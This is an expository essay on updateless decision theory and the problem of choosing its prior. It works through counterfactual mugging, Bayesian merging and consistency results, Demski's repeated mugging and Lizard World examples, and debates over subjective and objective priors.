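# Choosing the prior for an agent that commits to a policy before learning

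## How an agent that chooses whole policies uses its prior

Bayesian decision theory is a mathematical account of how to act under uncertainty. Before observing anything, an agent has a *prior*, which is a probability distribution over the ways the world might be, and a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number for how good it is. After an observation, the agent uses Bayes's rule to condition the prior on what it saw and get a *posterior*. It then takes the act with the highest expected utility under the posterior.

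In some decision theories, the agent chooses a *policy*, a complete rule for what to do after each possible observation. It chooses using its prior alone, without conditioning on evidence, and then follows the policy whatever it sees. Updateless decision theory is the best known of these theories. In most everyday problems, an updateless agent does exactly what an agent that updates (an "updateful" one) would do. In the exceptions, the updateless agent keeps acting on its prior after the evidence has contradicted it. Statisticians have devised many formal rules for choosing a prior, but nearly all are for agents that will go on to learn. It is far from obvious that any of these rules suits an agent that never replaces its prior.

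### Why the two ways of choosing usually agree

The 2026 notes for a statistics course at the University of Washington include a problem small enough to work through completely. A student wakes seven minutes before class. Walking always takes nine minutes, which would make the student two minutes late. The bus takes 3, 6, 9 or 12 minutes, depending on traffic. Before choosing, the student glances at the street, which looks either clear or busy, and it looks busy more often when traffic is bad.

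| Bus journey | Prior | Chance the street looks busy | Minutes late by bus | Minutes late on foot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 minutes | 1/4 | 0.4 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 minutes | 1/4 | 0.6 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 minutes | 1/4 | 0.8 | 5 | 2 |

The *likelihood* is the chance that the street looks busy under each kind of traffic. The *loss* is the number of minutes late, which is utility with the sign reversed.

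Suppose the student updates after seeing that the street looks busy. The student multiplies each prior probability by its likelihood and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives a posterior of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The bus now has an expected loss of 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 minutes, compared with 2 for walking, so the student walks. If the street looks clear, the posterior is 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the bus has an expected loss of 0.9 minutes, and the student takes it.

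Now suppose the student chooses the whole policy in bed. Each of the four possible policies has an expected loss, averaged over both the traffic and how the street will look, which statisticians call its *Bayes risk*. The Bayes risk is 1.75 minutes for always taking the bus, 2 for always walking, 1.45 for taking the bus only when the street looks clear, and 2.3 for taking it only when the street looks busy. Taking the bus only when the street looks clear has the lowest Bayes risk, and it is also what the updating student did.

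A step of algebra explains the match. Write π(θ) for the prior probability of world θ, p(x|θ) for the likelihood of observation x, δ(x) for the act that policy δ prescribes after x, and L for the loss. The Bayes risk is a double sum:

$$r(\delta)=\sum_\theta \pi(\theta)\sum_x p(x\mid\theta)\,L(\theta,\delta(x)).$$

By Bayes's rule, π(θ)p(x|θ) equals p(x)π(θ|x), where p(x) is the overall probability of x and π(θ|x) is the posterior. Swapping the order of summation gives

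$$r(\delta)=\sum_x p(x)\Big[\sum_\theta \pi(\theta\mid x)\,L(\theta,\delta(x))\Big].$$

Each bracket is the posterior expected loss after one observation, and the only part of the policy it depends on is the act prescribed for that observation. The agent can therefore minimize the total by minimizing each bracket separately.

This argument needs a proper prior, one whose probabilities add up to 1. Statisticians often use weightings with an infinite total, and the equivalence can fail for those. The argument also needs finite expectations, because reordering infinitely many terms can change their sum. The University of Washington notes establish the result by assuming that losses are never negative and that a best act exists after almost every observation (what a policy does after an observation of probability zero doesn't affect its Bayes risk). The agent must also be free to choose each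 act separately. Classical hypothesis testing doesn't allow this, because it caps the rate of false alarms across all possible data, so rejecting after one result limits how often the test can reject after others.

The remaining condition, which matters most here, is that the data must not depend on the policy, and the loss must depend on it only through the act the agent actually takes. For example, the street looks the same whatever the student has planned. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, a pseudonymous explainer (AlephNeil, 2010), describes when the ordinary recipe works. An agent that acts several times and remembers everything can still use it, working backwards from the last act. The recipe fails for a forgetful agent, such as a driver who cannot tell the first exit from the second, because how likely he is to be at the second depends on how often his own policy has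 him drive past the first. It also fails when something in the environment responds to the agent's policy before the agent has carried it out.

### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) gives the standard example of an environment that responds in this way. Omega, an honest and infallible predictor, tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks the agent for $100. Had it landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 after tails. Nesov excluded the easy reasons to pay. The agent didn't know about the arrangement before the toss, so it could not have signed a contract. Omega will never come back. The coin is also deterministic, so there is no sizeable share of parallel worlds in which it lands heads and someone collects the $10,000.

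The policy of paying has an *ex ante* value, calculated from the prior before any observation, of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. The policy of refusing is worth $0. Under the posterior, heads has probability zero, so paying loses $100 and refusing is the better choice.

What the agent receives in the heads world depends on what its policy prescribes after tails. The bracket for heads in the double sum therefore contains an act from the bracket for tails, so minimising each bracket separately no longer minimises the total.

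Nothing here needs a fair coin. If the agent's prior probability for heads is p, the paying policy is better than refusing when

$$10{,}000\,p-100\,(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is, when } p>\tfrac{1}{101}.$$

So an updateless agent that began with a 2% probability of heads values paying at $102, and it pays. One that began with 0.5% values paying at minus $49.50 and refuses. Both have seen the coin, both are certain that it landed tails, and they need not disagree about any present fact. They act differently because of what each thought before the toss. An updateful agent refuses at every value of p, and for it the old probability of heads has become irrelevant. (If Omega repeats the mugging, the cost of a badly chosen p mounts up.)

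Whether the agent should pay depends on its prior over predictors as well as its prior about the coin. In the comments under *Counterfactual Mugging*, a reader introduced No-mega, an equally reliable predictor who pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let q be the prior probability of meeting No-mega, and 1 − q that of meeting Omega with its fair coin. The paying policy is then worth 4,950(1 − q) dollars and the refusing policy 10,000q, so the agent should pay only if q is below about 0.33. An updateless agent gives the worlds with No-mega their full prior weight even after it meets Omega and knows that it is not in one of them. Another commenter replied that No-mega can be ignored once Omega appears, because the chance that Omega exists is then about 1, but only an updateful agent can reason this way. Whether an updateless agent pays therefore depends on how likely it thought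 such predictors were before it met one, and it is hard to say what would make one such prior correct.

An agent can update on "tails" and still pay. If Omega makes its prediction by simulating the agent, an agent that hears "tails" cannot rule out that it is the simulated one, whose answer decides whether the real agent gets $10,000. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) develops this idea for causal decision theory, in which an agent judges an act by what it would cause. The paper adds a rule for the agent's beliefs about where in the world it is. One result covers problems in which everything that depends on the policy just reproduces the agent's own probabilities of acting. In these problems, under one such rule, the agent can stick to a policy exactly when no small shift of probability towards any single act would raise ex ante expected utility.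 Because this condition only considers small shifts, a policy can meet it without being the best one overall.

Even under the simulation argument, the decision in Nesov's case depends on the prior. The simulated agent hears "tails" in the heads world and the real agent hears it in the tails world, so hearing it is no evidence about the coin. The probability of heads stays at p, and the threshold is again 1/101.

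### Updateless decision theory

The theory on which an agent pays without any such detour began with Wei Dai's (2009) LessWrong post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai describes the agent as an algorithm that receives a string X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return a string Y. The algorithm has a list of programs that the world might be, and preferences about how those programs run. In the simple case, these preferences reduce to a probability for each program and a utility for each way it could run. When the algorithm receives X, it works out how the programs would run if it returned each possible Y, and returns the Y with the highest expected utility.

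The algorithm can ignore programs that never present S with X and contain nothing that depends on S's answer to X, but it never sets their probability to zero and rescales the rest. A program in which the coin lands the other way and Omega consults a prediction of S does depend on that answer, so it stays in the calculation and the algorithm pays.

The agent still responds to evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball is red and receives a logarithmic score. The policy with the best average score over all orders of drawing is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red: 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball, and 3/8 after two. Conditioning gives the same numbers. The agent's observations are inputs to its policy and don't change its weights on the possible worlds.

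The 2009 version was flawed because it chose one output at a time. Suppose an agent sees one face of a coin and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if it would have chosen differently on seeing the other face. If it thinks there is a 90% chance it would take the $10 on the other face, taking $10 is worth $9 and taking $20 is worth $2. So it takes the $10, whichever face it sees. Dai fixed this by having the agent choose the whole mapping from inputs to outputs.

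Tyrrell McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out both versions formally. Let E stand for a complete set of histories of the possible programs, U(E) for its utility, and M for the probability that the algorithm gives to E. The original version, UDT1, receives X and picks the output Y that maximises

$$\sum_E M(X,Y,E)\,U(E).$$

The revised version, UDT1.1, looks at no input until it has found the mapping f that maximises

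$$\sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E),$$

and then it returns f(X). In the coin example it compares "always $10", "always $20" and the two mixed mappings, which earn nothing, and it settles on $20. The updateless agent defined by its best policy is an agent of this later kind.

However, choosing among whole mappings would not be enough by itself. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) separates "updatelessness" from "policy selection" because an agent that selects a policy while conditioning on its observations does not get the desired effect. After tails, such an agent would assign heads a probability of zero when comparing the paying policy with the refusing one, so it would refuse.

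The usual reason for wanting an updateless agent is that it never has cause to wish it had committed itself in advance. Before the toss, an updateful agent could see the value of Nesov's suggested contract, under which it loses $1,000 if it later refuses Omega. Without the contract, it refuses after the toss. It would have done better to sign the contract, even though its preferences did not change in between. An updateless agent already does what the contract would have forced it to do.

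Academic philosophers had been debating whether it counts against a decision rule that it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) described sequences of choices in which standard decision theory leads such agents to disaster, but argued that this is no fault in the theory. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Christopher Meacham (2010) argued that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and concluded that philosophers should reject it. If Meacham is right, the updateful agent's regret in front of Omega does count against its decision rule.

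The case against paying is that when Omega asks for the money, the agent already knows that the coin has landed and that the $10,000 will never arrive. Nesov left open whether paying is an example of winning. One popular answer in the comments was that if you want to be the sort of person who pays after tails, you had better pay after tails. That doesn't seem to settle the dispute, since a critic can ask why you should still want to be that sort of person once you know the coin landed tails.

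Much probably depends on what the agent values. Some values are *indexical*, meaning that they refer to the agent's own position, as when someone cares about the money in their own pocket in the world that turned out to be real. Such an agent cares no more about the $10,000 in the heads world than about a stranger's money. Dai's utility function ranges over entire histories of possible worlds and cannot represent such values. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai put this first in a list of unsolved problems, acknowledged that humans seem to have indexical values, and expressed uncertainty about whether the theory is "even on the right track".

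In the essay *Coherent care*, Abram Demski, a researcher on the foundations of rational agency, points out that someone who accepts the theory anyway still has to find the prior. Demski treats a decision problem as a function that takes in a decision procedure and returns a world and a utility. Along the way, the function presents the procedure with situations, each made up of the agent's current beliefs and the acts open to it. If the beliefs include causal information, causal decision theory can work from these situations. Its main rival, evidential decision theory, can also work from them, since it judges an act by what the act would be evidence for.

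An updateless procedure cannot use the agent's current beliefs as its prior, because those beliefs are posteriors, and in counterfactual mugging they give heads zero probability. Each problem of this kind has an optimal updateless procedure, but no single procedure is optimal for all of them. The procedure needs a separate prior, which Demski considers a real drawback of the theory. The drawback is minor if the agent's design already includes a prior, as it does in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that starts with a weight on every computable environment. For other agents, someone has to specify the prior, including which mathematical truths it should already contain.

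## Why evidence may never correct the prior of such an agent

Evidence does not protect an updateless agent from a badly chosen prior in the problems where updateless and updateful agents choose differently. Bayesian statisticians usually answer the complaint that priors are arbitrary by saying that enough data will remove the differences between them, so a bad prior is only a temporary handicap. *Essays on Learning and Induction* gives the usual form of this defence, in which two agents that give probability zero to the same events are each certain that shared evidence will eventually bring them into agreement. The defence has gaps even for agents that update.

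### How data wash out a prior

Take a coin with an unknown chance of heads. Statisticians usually give this chance a Beta(α, β) prior, whose mean is α/(α + β). After k heads in n tosses, Bayes's rule turns the prior into Beta(α + k, β + n − k), with mean

$$\frac{\alpha+k}{\alpha+\beta+n}.$$

The two parameters therefore work like counts of heads and tails from imaginary earlier tosses. Suppose one agent starts with Beta(1,1), under which every possible chance of heads is equally likely. Another starts with Beta(90,10), as if it had seen 90 heads in 100 tosses. The coin then lands heads 60% of the time.

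| Tosses | Heads | Mean from Beta(1,1) | Mean from Beta(90,10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.583 | 0.873 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.598 | 0.750 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 0.600 | 0.627 |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 0.600 | 0.603 |

After ten tosses the second agent's hundred imaginary ones still dominate its estimate. After 10,000 they make up about 1% of its evidence.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962, and QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, works through the proof. Let P and Q be two agents' probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. After n observations, let d_n be the largest gap between the probabilities that the agents now give to any future event A:

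$$d_n=\sup_A\,\big|P(A\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)-Q(A\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\big|.$$

The theorem requires only *absolute continuity*, which means that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. When this condition holds, d_n tends to zero with Q-probability 1. If it also holds the other way round, both agents are certain that their opinions will merge.

The proof tracks the ratio of the probability of the history so far under Q to its probability under P. Absolute continuity ensures that this ratio converges to a finite, positive limit with Q-probability 1. Serious disagreement about what comes next would keep changing the ratio, so once it has nearly stopped changing, the two agents must be making nearly the same predictions.

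The condition is more demanding than it looks. Suppose one agent is certain that a coin's chance of heads is 0.6 and another is certain that it is 0.7. Both give some probability to every finite run of tosses, yet d_n stays at 1 for ever, because they disagree completely about the long-run frequency. (Agents can come to agree in a weaker sense without absolute continuity. *Compatible Measures and Merging* gives conditions under which their predictions of the near future become close at almost all times.)

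Merging can also be slow. QuantEcon simulated two agents with Beta(1,8) and Beta(8,1) priors watching tosses of a coin whose chance of heads was 0.65. After 600 tosses, their probabilities for the next toss differed by about 0.01, but d_n had fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23. The Blackwell-Dubins theorem does not cover this coin, because both agents gave probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65. They still merge, but proving this requires a different theorem, which shows that both posteriors approach the same bell curve around the observed frequency.

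### Where learning fails even for agents that update

Agents whose beliefs merge could still agree on something false. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, asked when a posterior converges on the truth. When an experiment has finitely many possible outcomes, such as a coin toss or die roll, the posterior converges as long as the prior does not exclude the true parameter values. Joseph Doob had proved in 1948 that, in far more general settings, a Bayesian's prior assigns probability one to convergence. The parameter values for which convergence fails have prior probability zero, but the true value may be one of them.

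The posterior can fail to converge on the truth when the die has a face for every positive integer. In 1963 Freedman constructed a prior over all the probability distributions such a die could have. The true distribution was geometric with parameter 1/4, and the prior gave positive probability to every neighbourhood of it, but the posterior converged on a geometric distribution with parameter 3/4. In one topological sense, the posterior fails to converge on the truth for most pairs of a prior and a true distribution.

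Bayesians tended to reply that nobody would use a prior like that. Diaconis and Freedman therefore tested a prior that a practising Bayesian had suggested. The task was to estimate a quantity from measurements whose errors have an unknown but symmetric distribution. For some error distributions with three peaks, the Bayesian estimate keeps swinging between two wrong values, one on each side of the truth, while the mean or median of the measurements converges to the truth. Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, had already found that mixing a well-behaved prior with a lump of probability on a single distribution can stop its estimates from converging. Diaconis and Freedman concluded that in high-dimensional problems "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have".

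One remedy is to choose the prior from a class that Freedman found for distributions on the integers. Posteriors from these priors converge to the truth, whatever it is, and the class contains priors arbitrarily close to any prior a statistician might start with. Diaconis and Freedman also recommended a "what if" method, in which the statistician invents some data, computes the posterior, and reconsiders the prior if the posterior looks unreasonable. Lin (2025), in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, defends a general approach of this kind, which starts from norms for posteriors and works backwards to constraints on priors.

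These remedies can all be used to evaluate a prior by the posteriors it leads to, which makes sense for an agent that acts on its posterior. An updateless agent may not act on its posterior, so its prior could pass every such check and still lead it to choose a terrible policy.

### A mugging that never ends

In ordinary problems, the prior washes out for updateless agents too. Suppose an updateless agent with the Beta(90,10) prior is betting on coin tosses. Its best policy is to bet as if the chance of heads were 0.603 after 6,000 heads in 10,000 tosses. The other agent's best policy uses 0.600, and the difference will rarely matter.

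The trouble comes when what happens in one possible world depends on what the agent would do in another. Suppose the agent has observed x. The expected utility of a policy δ under the prior π splits into two parts:

$$\sum_{\theta\ \text{fits}\ x}\pi(\theta)\,u(\theta,\delta)\;+\sum_{\theta\ \text{ruled out by}\ x}\pi(\theta)\,u(\theta,\delta).$$

Here u(θ, δ) is the expected utility of following δ in world θ. An updateful agent drops the second sum. For an updateless agent, the worlds in that sum keep their initial weights, and no further evidence can reduce those weights.

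*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) gives an extreme example of this, a repeated version of counterfactual mugging. Omega's coin has landed tails, and the agent hands over $100. Omega then returns every week, forever, to ask for another $100 because of the same toss. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 each week, provided that its simulation of the agent in the tails world paid that week.

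Demski assumes that each dollar is worth as much as the last but that later weeks count for less, which keeps the totals finite. By the prior, each week is worth the same $4,950 as a single mugging. If week t counts for γᵗ, with γ below 1, the policy of always paying is worth

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}4{,}950\,\gamma^t=\frac{4{,}950}{1-\gamma}.$$

Every week adds a positive amount to this sum, so under the prior there is never a good week to stop. After ten years the agent has paid about $52,000 and knows that it will never get anything back.

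Merging of opinions does not help here. The opinions of the two updateless agents who gave heads prior probabilities of 2% and 0.5% have already merged once both see tails, yet one pays every week and the other refuses. Neither can learn anything more about the coin that would make them act alike.

If Omega instead tossed a new coin each week, an agent that always paid would win about half the time and gain an average of about $4,950 a week in the actual world.

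Demski suspects that many people who would happily pay at first will feel foolish by the hundredth week. The unease may be greater if Omega uses a binary digit of pi instead of a coin, because then the world in which the agent gets paid is logically impossible. An earlier LessWrong post, *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, raised the same worry, that an agent with an unchanging prior over mathematical facts seems bound to keep paying even after the digit becomes as obvious to it as 2+2=4.

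Some readers thought paying forever was correct. Wei Dai commented under Demski's post that he had no objection to how updateless decision theory handles the repeated mugging. Another commenter couldn't see how the repeated mugging differs from a single one in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. A third would always pay if the mugging depended on a coin, but leaned towards never paying if it depended on a digit of pi, since a world with a different digit would probably conflict with other things the agent knows.

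The point about recurring payments seems right. If utility is linear in money, repetition only increases the amount at stake, and someone who accepts the argument for paying once has no new reason to refuse. Demski later granted that the example only persuades people who already share the intuition, and put more weight on a different example.

### Lizard World

Discussions of counterfactual mugging usually assume that the agent's prior matches the description of the problem, but a real agent would have to find out what problem it faces. In Demski's version, the agent has been around for some time, has learned a fair amount about the world, and now has strong evidence that Omega is standing in front of it. That evidence would be enough for an updateful agent, but an updateless agent would act as the textbook problem predicts only if nothing else in its prior swayed its choice of policy.

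Demski doubts that this is plausible. Suppose the agent's prior gives a 50% chance of ending up on Earth and a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World, where the inhabitants value updateful behaviour for its own sake. They richly reward anyone whose policy is to act as an updateful agent would, ignoring anything the agent does to earn this reward. The agent finds itself on Earth and meets Omega. If the lizards' reward is large enough, the agent refuses to pay Omega because a policy of refusing is rewarded in Lizard World, even though it knows it is on Earth.

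The probability can be far smaller than 50%. Suppose Lizard World has a prior weight of one in a million and the lizards would pay $10 billion. (Utility is still linear in money.)

| Policy | Expected gain from Omega | Expected gain from the lizards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Omega | $4,950 | $0 | $4,950 |
| Refuse Omega | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

So the agent refuses. Even a lifetime of evidence that it lives on Earth would not change the $10,000 in the table.

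In this case the updateless agent does what an updateful one would have done anyway. But if the lizards instead paid the same $10 billion to anyone whose policy was to burn $1,000 on arriving on Earth, an updateful agent would see that it was on Earth and keep its money. The updateless agent would burn it, since $10,000 is more than $1,000.

It is hard to fix this by leaving such worlds out of the prior, because an agent needs a broad prior to learn, and a broad prior is likely to contain many strange worlds.

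Dai asked whether only updateless agents have this problem. An ordinary Bayesian might give a high prior probability to a god who never intervenes on Earth but rewards people after death for not eating apples, and would then never eat one. A reasonable prior would presumably give such gods very little weight, and Dai wondered why it would not solve the problem of the lizards in the same way.

Demski agreed that both kinds of agent have the problem with gods, but argued that updateless agents have a second problem on top of it, and one that is harder to fix. An updateful agent has three sources of help:

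- Its hypotheses make predictions, so evidence can raise or lower their probability.
- A prior that favours simple hypotheses will mostly either lead the agent to believe in such gods only when there is good reason, or mark them down from the start for being complicated.
- Someone can correct the agent's estimates of how good various outcomes would be.

None of these does much about Lizard World. Only the hypothesis's prior weight counts, and neither bad predictions nor feedback changes that weight. The hypothesis may also be fairly simple, because if the lizards reward a type of behaviour in every world, it doesn't need a description that picks out Earth.

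Demski seems to be right that Dai's god differs from the lizards. Nothing that people see before they die counts against Dai's god, so even an updateful agent has to rely on its prior there. Ordinary evidence refutes the lizard hypothesis at once, but both kinds of hypothesis can influence an updateless agent. Dai could still be right that a good prior would solve the problem, but that prior would have to make the probability of each strange world, multiplied by the reward it offers, small compared with what is at stake in the real world. Low probability alone isn't enough. A ceiling on utility would help, as Demski acknowledges. If no outcome could be worth more than $1 billion, a one-in-a-million world could contribute at most $1,000 to the expected value, and the agent would pay Omega after all.

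Another commenter suggested that the strange worlds might cancel out, since for every world that rewards refusing, there may be an anti-lizard world that punishes it. How closely their weights have to match depends on the size of the rewards. With $10 billion at stake on each side, the agent pays Omega as long as the anti-lizard world has a little over half the weight of Lizard World. With $10 trillion, the two weights have to agree to within about one part in 2,000. Demski admitted overstating the problem, but did not expect everything to cancel, and still claimed that unless someone designs the prior with this in mind, there will probably be many situations in which other possible worlds influence the agent more than its knowledge of its own world does.

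The problem does not depend on lizards. Demski's example in the comments is an agent that is unsure what it ought to value. In one world it should make rainbows, which are worth 100. In the other it should make puppies, which are harder to make and are worth 90. The agent considers the two worlds equally likely and will find out which one it is in. Making the right thing in each world has an expected value of 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows and 45 for always making puppies. So an updateless agent adapts to what it finds, as one would hope.

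Now suppose that each set of values also covers what the agent would make in the other world. Always making rainbows then satisfies the rainbow values in both worlds, so its expected value is ½ × 200 = 100. Making the right thing in each world is still worth 95. The agent therefore always makes rainbows, even after it discovers that puppies were the right thing to make.

### Two conditions for learning

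Demski proposed two conditions that would rule out this kind of behaviour. Both refer to the beliefs the agent would have if it did update: the prior P₀, then P₁ after the first observation, P₂ after the second, and so on.

*Learning-UDT* requires that, for every n, there is a time after which the agent always makes the decisions that updateless decision theory would recommend with Pₙ as the prior. This includes P₀, so the agent must eventually act as an ordinary updateless agent with its original prior. It must also eventually act as if it had started from P₁, P₂ and each of the others, which is possible only if updateless decision theory eventually recommends the same decisions under all of these priors.

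In the repeated mugging, paying every week is best under the original prior, but refusing every week is best under the beliefs the agent would have after seeing tails, so no behaviour satisfies both. Lizard World creates the same conflict. Learning-UDT therefore mainly restricts the prior and the environment, by requiring that the connections between possible worlds eventually stop affecting the agent's decisions.

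*Eventual Learning* changes the decision theory instead. At time t, the agent follows updateless decision theory with P_f(t), its beliefs from time f(t), as its prior, where f(t) grows without limit. The agent acts on old beliefs, but each observation eventually enters the prior. If f(t) = t, the agent is simply updateful, so Demski has a slower-growing f in mind.

For example, let f(t) be the square root of t, rounded down. An agent that sees the coin land tails in week 20 does not take this into account until week 400. In the repeated mugging, it pays 380 times, at a total cost of $38,000, and then stops. If Omega instead tosses a new coin every week, the same agent keeps paying and profits. In week 400 it acts on its beliefs from week 20, which may already reflect plenty of evidence that Omega is honest but can't reflect week 400's toss.

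An agent that satisfied Eventual Learning and followed ordinary updateless decision theory would satisfy Learning-UDT. Eventual Learning alone allows an agent to abandon its original prior. According to that prior, the agent in the single-coin case gives up an expected $4,950 for every week after it stops paying. At the start, it would therefore have wanted to commit to never stopping, and avoiding that sort of regret was the main reason for being updateless.

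Demski attributes this objection to an imaginary critic. The critic argues that an updateless agent departs from what looks best in its own world only when it has a good reason, and that Eventual Learning requires it to ignore good reasons after a while. A comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* makes the similar point that, for an updateless agent, learning just means reacting to new information in the way its past self would have wanted.

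Demski replies that a reason that looks good by the prior is only as good as the prior. The critic also assumes that an updateless agent would not want to change itself. In 2024 Demski knew of no theorem showing this, and expected that an agent with a broad, ignorant prior would probably rewrite itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched some basic results on when agents using several versions of updateless decision theory would keep their own design. Such results depend on their assumptions, and they don't show that the prior was worth keeping.

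Demski does not insist on Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality, but uses it mainly to show that applying updateless decision theory to problems like Omega's assumes the agent was able to learn what problem it was in. One commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* thought that learning and updatelessness inevitably conflict, because an agent that learns eventually moves to something like a posterior and so gives up the connection to worlds that didn't happen. The commenter thought agents should stick to their priors about physics but learn about logic, which would mean paying forever on the coin but not on the digit of pi.

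The same commenter compares the problem to traps, which are mistakes an agent can't undo. An agent that worries enough about traps never explores, so learning theorists often assume there are none. Demski suggests similarly assuming that possible worlds are connected only to a limited extent. The critic replies that someone would then have to explain why the limit holds in reality, and Demski concedes that nothing in reality rules out an endless mugging or a Lizard World. It is still an open problem whether any prior is rich enough for an agent to learn about situations like Omega's, yet free of worlds that would stop the agent from acting on what it learns.

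## What would make one prior the right one

Whether Lizard World belongs in an agent's prior depends on what the prior is for. The prior might record what the agent believes, and then the only possible mistake is to misreport those beliefs. It might have to meet a standard that the agent didn't choose, which would make some coherent priors mistaken. Or it might measure how much the agent cares about each possible world, so that choosing a prior is part of choosing values. Statisticians mostly argue about whether priors are personal or objective. The idea that priors measure care is less familiar, but it suits updateless decision theory well and changes what an "uninformative" prior could mean.

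### The prior as the agent's own belief

Subjective Bayesians, such as Leonard Savage and Bruno de Finetti, hold that the laws of probability are the only constraint on an agent's degrees of belief before evidence arrives. A prior is then correct if it matches what the agent believes. On this view, neither of the two agents who gave heads 2% and 0.5% before meeting Omega made a mistake, although only one of them pays.

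David Matolcsi resists this conclusion in *Probabilities are not the right concept*. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is in the next room, most people wouldn't treat this as a matter of taste, like preferring vanilla to chocolate. A subjectivist can answer that the person has seen many rooms without Bigfoot and should have learned from that. But this criticism of the person's posterior works only if their prior let them generalise from one room to the next, and coherence doesn't require such a prior.

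In practice, people's beliefs may also not be definite enough to write down as a prior. Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Testing for Priors*, is broadly sympathetic to the subjective view but points out that it doesn't help someone who is unsure which prior represents their beliefs. For example, a statistician who wants to estimate a distribution without assuming anything about its shape needs a prior over all possible distributions. Specifying one generally takes infinitely many numbers, more than anyone has opinions about.

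Lopez-Wild's method starts from what would surprise the agent. Suppose you are about to toss irregular coins made of an unknown material. You can't say how probable each sequence of tosses is, but you would be surprised to see 101010101010 or 111111000000, where 1 stands for heads. So you write a program that lists longer and longer surprising sequences. Formally, the program generates sets U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on, each contained in the one before. An infinite sequence of tosses belongs to a set if the program lists one of its opening runs for that set, and the sets must not all contain every sequence. A prior μ is *compatible* with this test if

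$$\mu(U_n)\le 2^{-n}\quad\text{for every } n.$$

The sequences that stay in every set therefore have probability zero. You then choose one of the compatible priors, or mix several.

Lopez-Wild proves that a computer program can gradually rule out the incompatible priors. If you cannot decide between the compatible priors on some computable list, you can take a weighted average of them. The average is also compatible, and each prior on the list assigns probability one to the average's posteriors merging with its own. A sequence is typical under the average exactly when it is typical under at least one prior on the list.

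The paper also states that every test has a compatible prior that a computer can calculate, but this needs an extra condition. The proof gives U₁ probability zero and divides the probability equally wherever the surviving sequences fork. Some apparent forks may lead to dead ends, and no program can detect all the dead ends in advance.

One counterexample uses two lists of whole numbers, A and B, with no number in common. A computer can generate each list, but no program can sort all the whole numbers into two groups with A in one and B in the other. Logicians have long known that such lists exist. Let every set in the test contain the sequences with tails at some position in A or heads at some position in B. A compatible prior must then give heads probability 1 at every position in A and 0 at every position in B. If a computer could calculate the prior's probability of heads at every position,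 even roughly, it could sort the numbers into those two groups. The test therefore has compatible priors, but a computer can't calculate any of them.

The bigger problem for an updateless agent is that the method allows priors that lead to different decisions. Suppose one prior gives heads a 2% chance on the first toss, another gives it 0.5%, and both treat all later tosses as fair. Let Uₙ contain the sequences in which the n tosses after the first all land heads. Both priors are compatible with this test, but if Omega bases its offer on the first toss, an agent with one prior pays and an agent with the other refuses. Lopez-Wild accepts that subjective and objective Bayesians will still disagree about how to choose among compatible priors, but argues that the choice matters little because the opinions will merge. Merging doesn't help an updateless agent, because it acts on its prior rather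 than its updated opinions.

### A standard beyond the agent's beliefs

Objective Bayesians think coherence is too weak a requirement. The physicist Edwin Jaynes held that people with the same prior information should assign the same prior probabilities. Default priors, such as those based on symmetry or maximum entropy, are attempts to specify those probabilities.

Dai is undecided about what would make one prior the right one. In a reply to Demski's essay on the endless mugging, Dai doubted that the prior is simply subjective, and described working out what priors are and what they should contain as part of the overall project of philosophy.

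Demski thinks using updateless decision theory already commits people to some standard for priors, and that the standard can't just be accuracy. In counterfactual mugging, the most accurate prior gives tails probability 1, and an agent with that prior refuses to pay. Anyone who thinks the agent should pay has to say ½ was the right probability for a coin that was always going to land tails. Demski calls this kind of correctness "subjectively objective". Roughly, the standard is our own, but we can still be wrong about what it requires, much as someone can think killing is wrong without thinking their disapproval makes it wrong.

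To justify a prior of ½ for a coin toss, Demski suggests calling the toss fair if it fits naturally into a series of tosses that seems to settle near half heads and has no other pattern that an agent of limited intelligence could exploit. This is a start, but someone still has to decide which series the toss belongs to, and it is hard to see which one Lizard World would belong to.

Demski supports the idea with a thought experiment. Suppose an AI's designers know exactly what humans value but have only narrowed the human prior down to two candidates. They can't tell which is correct, but the AI will be able to. If they build an updateless AI with an even mixture of the two, it may keep making sacrifices for the wrong candidate even after learning that it is wrong. The designers would presumably want the AI to update on which prior is correct. Demski thinks people are in the same position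 with their own priors, since they are still working out which one to endorse.

The thought experiment is a good argument against fixing a prior too early. It is a weaker argument that a correct prior exists, because a subjectivist could say the designers are just uncertain about what humans believe. Demski thinks that description is subtly wrong and that the designers are uncertain about which beliefs people *should* endorse, but the example works equally well under either description.

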